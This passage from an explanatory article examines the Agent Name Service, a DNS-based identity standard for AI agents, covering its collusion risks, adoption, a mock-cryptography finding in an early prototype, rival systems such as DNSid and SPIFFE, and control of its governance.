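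If the agent had presented an ANS identity certificate, WorkOS could have traced it to a domain and probably to the researcher much sooner. But the researcher had little reason to register an agent that was never supposed to leave its test environment, and a criminal would have good reason not to. A service could keep out unnamed agents by refusing any caller without an ANS certificate, but it still wouldn't know who had sent them.

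### Collusion between the RA and the log operator

The log is a check on the RA only if the two are independent. Each log entry identifies the part of the RA that processed the registration, so if an attacker takes over that part, auditors can find everything it submitted. Courtney and colleagues say this protection fails if the operators of the RA and the log collude, and they note that the same company may run both. Such a company could register an agent for a domain whose owner never applied, or remove an entry and sign a new root.

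Their main remedy is to publish the log's root at intervals on an outside ledger that neither operator controls. *HCS-27 Standard*, the specification for these checkpoints, lets the publisher set the interval and gives five minutes as an example. Once a root is on the ledger, the operators can't remove or backdate the entries it covers without contradicting it. They can still tamper with entries made since the last checkpoint, and a dishonest operator could choose a long interval.

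The ledger also does not establish that an entry is true. If the operators add a registration that the domain's owner never requested, the next checkpoint will cover it along with the real ones. The owner would have to find the false entry and object.

The other remedy is federation, in which one organization runs the RA that registers an agent and another runs the log. Collusion would then require two organizations. Courtney and colleagues list a federated network of RAs as future work, so an early adopter may have to rely on a single company for both the RA and the log.

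DANE offers some protection in the meantime. Under the draft, the RA must not have permission to change the DNS records that hold certificate fingerprints, so if the RA and the log operator invented a registration for support.example.com, they couldn't publish a matching fingerprint in the retailer's DNS. If the retailer had published its own fingerprint and signed its domain with DNSSEC, a client that checked the fingerprint would reject the impostor's server.

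## Adoption, rival proposals and the dispute over who should run agent identity

GoDaddy, which sells domain names and certificates, has done much of the work of turning ANS into software. Its engineers say they built its ANS registry in a few months by connecting systems the company already ran. The Linux news site It's FOSS reported that these systems include a certificate service with more than 100 million active certificates. By 20 November 2025, GoDaddy had opened an alpha (early test) version of its programming interface to the public.

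According to Huang, the alpha combined the six-part names of the 2025 design with the DNS records and transparency log of the 2026 redesign. GoDaddy lists "know-your-customer" checks of an agent provider's identity as the first step in registration. The only check the April draft requires for every agent is control of the domain, so another company's RA could skip the customer check. A client that wanted that protection would need to know which RA had admitted the agent.

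The Linux Foundation announced on 23 June 2026 that it intended to take on ANS, and launched the project on 10 November with support from eleven organizations. Sugue lists them as Cisco, Cloudflare, DigiCert, DistributedApps.ai, GoDaddy, HOL (Hashgraph Online), Infoblox, OWASP, Radix, Salesforce and Trustmodel.ai. The April draft lists four of these (Cisco, DistributedApps.ai, GoDaddy and OWASP) as author affiliations, so the other seven are better evidence of outside interest.

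Sugue writes that the eleven "contributed to or adopted" the standard, while the Foundation claims only their "support". Trustmodel.ai says it is linking its trust scores for agents to ANS identities, but Cloudflare and DigiCert endorsed the approach in their launch statements without naming a product that uses it.

### Working code and actual use

The project's reference implementation, written in the programming language Go, includes an RA, a transparency log and a program that verifies registrations offline. It's FOSS reported that the whole system starts on a developer's own computer in about a minute. Agent Name Service also offers libraries in Go, Rust and Java. The Go library, *ans-sdk-go* (2026), had reached version 0.1.17 by 23 June.

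The offline verifier partly fixes the problem that log proofs still work after a revocation. According to Le Fil IA, the client checks a signed receipt from the log and a short-lived token that confirms the registration's current status. A revocation can still take up to 2 hours and 10 minutes to reach an offline client. A payment agent could avoid most of that delay by checking online.

The Linux Foundation presents two integrations with other systems as early adoption of ANS. The directory of AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project for AI agents, can verify an agent's ANS identity. A search service called ANS Finder uses Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a protocol for finding agents and tools, and has passed ARD's conformance tests for registries. These integrations don't show how many agents use ANS, since AGNTCY's directory may list few agents that have an ANS identity.

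The sources used here include no public figure for how many agents companies have registered or how often clients verify them. The summary of the Foundation's launch announcement gives no number, and the log with 9.9 million entries in the April draft is only an example. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded two stars (bookmarks by users) and two forks (copies) for GoDaddy's code in mid-June 2026. These counts measure developers' interest rather than registrations, and GoDaddy had created the repository less than six weeks earlier.

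Dynamic, a digital wallet provider, has run something close to an outside test of ANS. Its developer guide explains how to register an agent's wallet under an ANS name so that other agents can check whom they are paying. Dynamic ran the whole process on a local machine against GoDaddy's reference implementation. The test shows that the parts work together, but not how they would withstand an attack or heavy traffic.

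### The finding of mock cryptography

A June 2026 review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that the ANS reference implementation used mock cryptography for demonstration, according to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*. Mock cryptography is code that imitates a security check without performing it, for instance by returning "valid" for every signature. Programmers use it to try out a design, but a real registry that relied on it would accept forgeries.

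The finding probably concerns different code from the project's current implementation. Huang's slides for the March 2026 ITU workshop link to a prototype on his own GitHub account. GoDaddy created its Go implementation separately in May. The Alliance's review describes features of the six-part name, which the redesign dropped, so the reviewers more likely examined Huang's prototype.

CircleID does not distinguish between the 2025 design of ANS and the redesign. It traces ANS to GoDaddy, although Huang and colleagues proposed it first. It also says that an agent's name shows what the agent does. Names in the 2025 design did this, but in the redesign they do so only if the operator chooses a descriptive domain.

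The Alliance says its own contributors helped create ANS, so its unfavorable finding goes against its interest and is more credible. But the finding can't be applied to GoDaddy's code without checking that code. Dynamic's test doesn't show whether signatures are actually verified, because a mock that accepted every signature would have completed the same steps. A better test would alter a certificate or a log entry and check that the verifier rejects it.

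### Alternatives and complements

Several other systems overlap with ANS, but most of them answer a different question about an agent.

| System | Question it answers | Relation to ANS |
|---|---|---|
| DNS-AID | Where can a client connect? | ANS uses its record format |
| DNSid | Who is accountable for the agent? | Direct competitor |
| ARD | Which agents or tools fit a task? | Can search for ANS agents |
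| A2A Agent Card | What does the operator claim the agent can do? | ANS can link the card to a domain |
| Decentralized Identifiers | Which keys belong to an identifier? | ANS supports two types |
| SPIFFE | Which program is running? | Mostly for use inside organizations |
| OAuth | What has the owner permitted? | Supplies the permissions that ANS lacks |

DNS-AID began at Infoblox, a company that sells DNS software, and the Linux Foundation (2026) launched it as a project on 27 May. It lets operators publish an agent's connection details in a type of DNS record that can hold a server's name, port and supported protocols together. DNS-AID started as a rival way to find agents, but ANS has since adopted its format. Rudra (2026), in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, reports that ANS adds one record, which points to the agent's entry in the log. GoDaddy, Cloudflare and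 Infoblox back both projects.

An operator could still choose DNS-AID without ANS. With DNSSEC and a certificate fingerprint in DNS, a client can confirm without an RA or log that whoever controls the domain published the endpoint. The log is useful if a thief takes over a supplier's DNS account for an hour, redirects the supplier's agent and then restores the records. DNS keeps no public history of the change. With ANS, the thief would have to register a new certificate to pass a log check. Control of the DNS account would be enough to register one, but the registration would leave a permanent entry for the supplier to find.

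DNSid competes with ANS more directly, because both use DNS to show who is responsible for an agent. Identity Digital, which runs domain endings, developed DNSid and spun it out in September 2026 as a company called Known. An agent's owner publishes one signed text record in DNS, which is simpler than an ANS registration with its certificates and log. Known has recruited Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, as an adviser. CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity* reports that Known has also appointed four advisers to broaden adoption.

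An operator could publish records for both ANS and DNSid, so the two systems compete mainly for adoption by the services that check those records. If a supplier's software recognized only DNSid, a payment agent's ANS certificate would be useless there. Supporting both systems would solve this, but every service would then have two sets of rules to maintain.

ARD handles search, which the 2025 design was meant to provide and the redesign left to others. A client sends a description of what it needs to a search service, which returns matching agents, tools or MCP servers. The *ARD Specification* also contains rules for linking an entry to its publisher and verifying that link, so it overlaps with ANS on identity. The conformance tests that ANS Finder passed check whether a registry follows the protocol, not whether its search results are useful or the agents it finds are competent.

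After finding an agent, a client can use its A2A Agent Card to learn its skills. ANS can connect the card to a registered domain, but the client still has to decide whether to trust the operator's description.

#### Identity without a registry

Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, let an operator create an identifier without applying to a central issuer. Software uses the identifier to look up a document that lists the operator's public keys. Different kinds of DID handle this lookup differently, which affects how much the operator still depends on other organizations.

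With did:key, the identifier itself encodes the public key, so nobody has to issue or host anything. But the operator can't replace a stolen key without changing the identifier, and a payment agent can't determine from a long string of characters which company it belongs to. With did:web, the operator hosts the DID document on a website. The identifier then contains a familiar domain and the operator can replace the keys, but the system again depends on DNS and website certificates.

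Le Fil IA reports that ANS lists both types as active ways to link an agent to an organization. ANS has postponed support for Legal Entity Identifiers, although the Foundation said in June that the framework supported them. The delay removes one possible check in the $50,000 case.

A proof of concept for Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers, also uses DIDs to implement the older design specified by Huang and colleagues. It is a different system from GoDaddy's implementation, so its results would not show how well the redesign works.

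#### Running programs and delegated permission

SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying running programs, usually within one organization. Software on each machine inspects a program, for instance by checking which packaged copy of the code it came from, and then gives it a short-lived certificate. This comes closer than ANS to verifying the code that is running. But outsiders have to trust the organization that inspected the program, and two organizations must exchange root keys before they can recognize each other's programs.

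A retailer could use SPIFFE for agents within its own systems and ANS for those that deal with unfamiliar companies. Running both would require more administration, but SPIFFE could give the retailer better control over which code could access the private key for its ANS certificate. Outsiders still couldn't tell from the public log what that code was.

OAuth handles permission by giving an agent a limited access token. In the payment case, the company's bank could use that token to check that the agent may send $50,000, and the agent could use ANS to check the supplier's domain. The current revision of ANS leaves out delegation, so it needs OAuth or something similar to establish whose authority an agent is acting under.

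ANS borrows one technique, DPoP, from OAuth. The agent signs details of each request to prove that it holds its private key.

### Promises about permissions and code

ANS's promoters have sometimes overstated what it can do. In June, the Linux Foundation said that ANS would let users verify an agent's permissions and whether its code had changed. In the Fortune article *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, Sine (2026), wrote that ANS would let agents confirm what other agents "are authorized to do" and let businesses check whether an agent's software matched its registered version.

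The claim about permissions contradicts the project's website, which says that ANS establishes identity and applications decide what an agent may do. The claim about software also fails, because the log records only the version the operator declares. Fortune discloses Sine's job and GoDaddy's contribution to ANS, and the article is best read as advocacy for the standard.

In Sine's example, a supplier buys an AI procurement agent that another business uses, keeps its software and domain the same, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's products. An ANS monitor might notice if the domain's registered owner changed, but if the supplier bought the whole company that owns the domain, the registration might stay the same. If the supplier then changed the agent's instructions without declaring a new version, the ANS checks would still succeed. The business using the agent would have to notice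 the biased recommendations or learn of the purchase from another source.

### How federated is ANS?

Every ANS name depends on DNS, which has a single root, although the Foundation described ANS in June as a "federated framework" that avoids centralized control. Each ending, such as .com, has one registry operator that maintains the official list of names. If the .com operator or the retailer's registrar suspended example.com, all the retailer's agents under that domain could become unreachable by name. The agents also need certificates from CAs that clients accept.

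Supporters can reply that DNS divides this power among many organizations. Root operators don't approve individual agents. A retailer can switch registrars without renaming its agents, run its own DNS servers, and choose among public CAs for its server certificates. These choices limit what any one company can charge or control, although the retailer still can't choose a different registry operator for .com.

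The case for ANS's own layer is weaker. Anyone can download and run the RA and log software, but other companies' clients won't automatically accept the results. If the retailer started its own RA, it would have to persuade those companies to install its private CA's root certificate. The design permits federation, but ANS won't provide much of it until clients can verify agents from several independently run RAs.

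Le Fil IA reports that the current specification makes the identity certificate optional, which may reduce dependence on a private CA. A client would still depend on an RA to register agents and on a log it trusts. Two companies could each run an RA and a log, and their registries would remain separate if each client recognized only one company's log.

### Who benefits, and who decides

CircleID also questions the domain industry's commercial interest in agent identity. At least five of ANS's eleven supporters (Cloudflare, DigiCert, GoDaddy, Infoblox and Radix) sell domain names, DNS services or certificates. Identity Digital has a similar interest in DNSid. These companies have useful experience with the systems agents would depend on, but they also profit when more organizations use those systems.

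A company with 500 agents could give each one a name, such as agent17.example.com, under a domain it already owns, so ANS won't necessarily lead to a new domain sale for every agent. In June, Infoblox's chief legal officer supported ANS on the grounds that organizations could use their existing domains without a gatekeeper. Running registries may bring in more money, because every new version of every agent needs another registration. A company could also sell monitoring, certificate management or customer checks.

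The main safeguard offered is open governance. Under the charter, meetings are meant to be open to the public, and discussions and decisions visible to everyone. A technical steering committee controls the specification, and Rudra reports that GoDaddy employees hold three of its first five seats. Huang and Michael Kantor, the president of HOL, hold the other two. If the committee decides by simple majority, GoDaddy's members can outvote the other two.

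The charter requires an election within 12 months, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats. On a committee of five, GoDaddy could then keep at most two, too few to control votes alone. But the limit applies to each company separately, so GoDaddy, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Infoblox and Radix could take one seat each. Companies that use agents but don't sell domain services would then have no vote on the committee.

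The software licenses also limit GoDaddy's control. The existing code uses the MIT license, which allows others to copy it and develop their own version. New contributions must use the Apache 2.0 license, which also grants users rights to any of the contributors' patents that cover their contributions. If others opposed GoDaddy's direction for the project, they could continue developing the code themselves, but they would still have to get clients to accept their registries.
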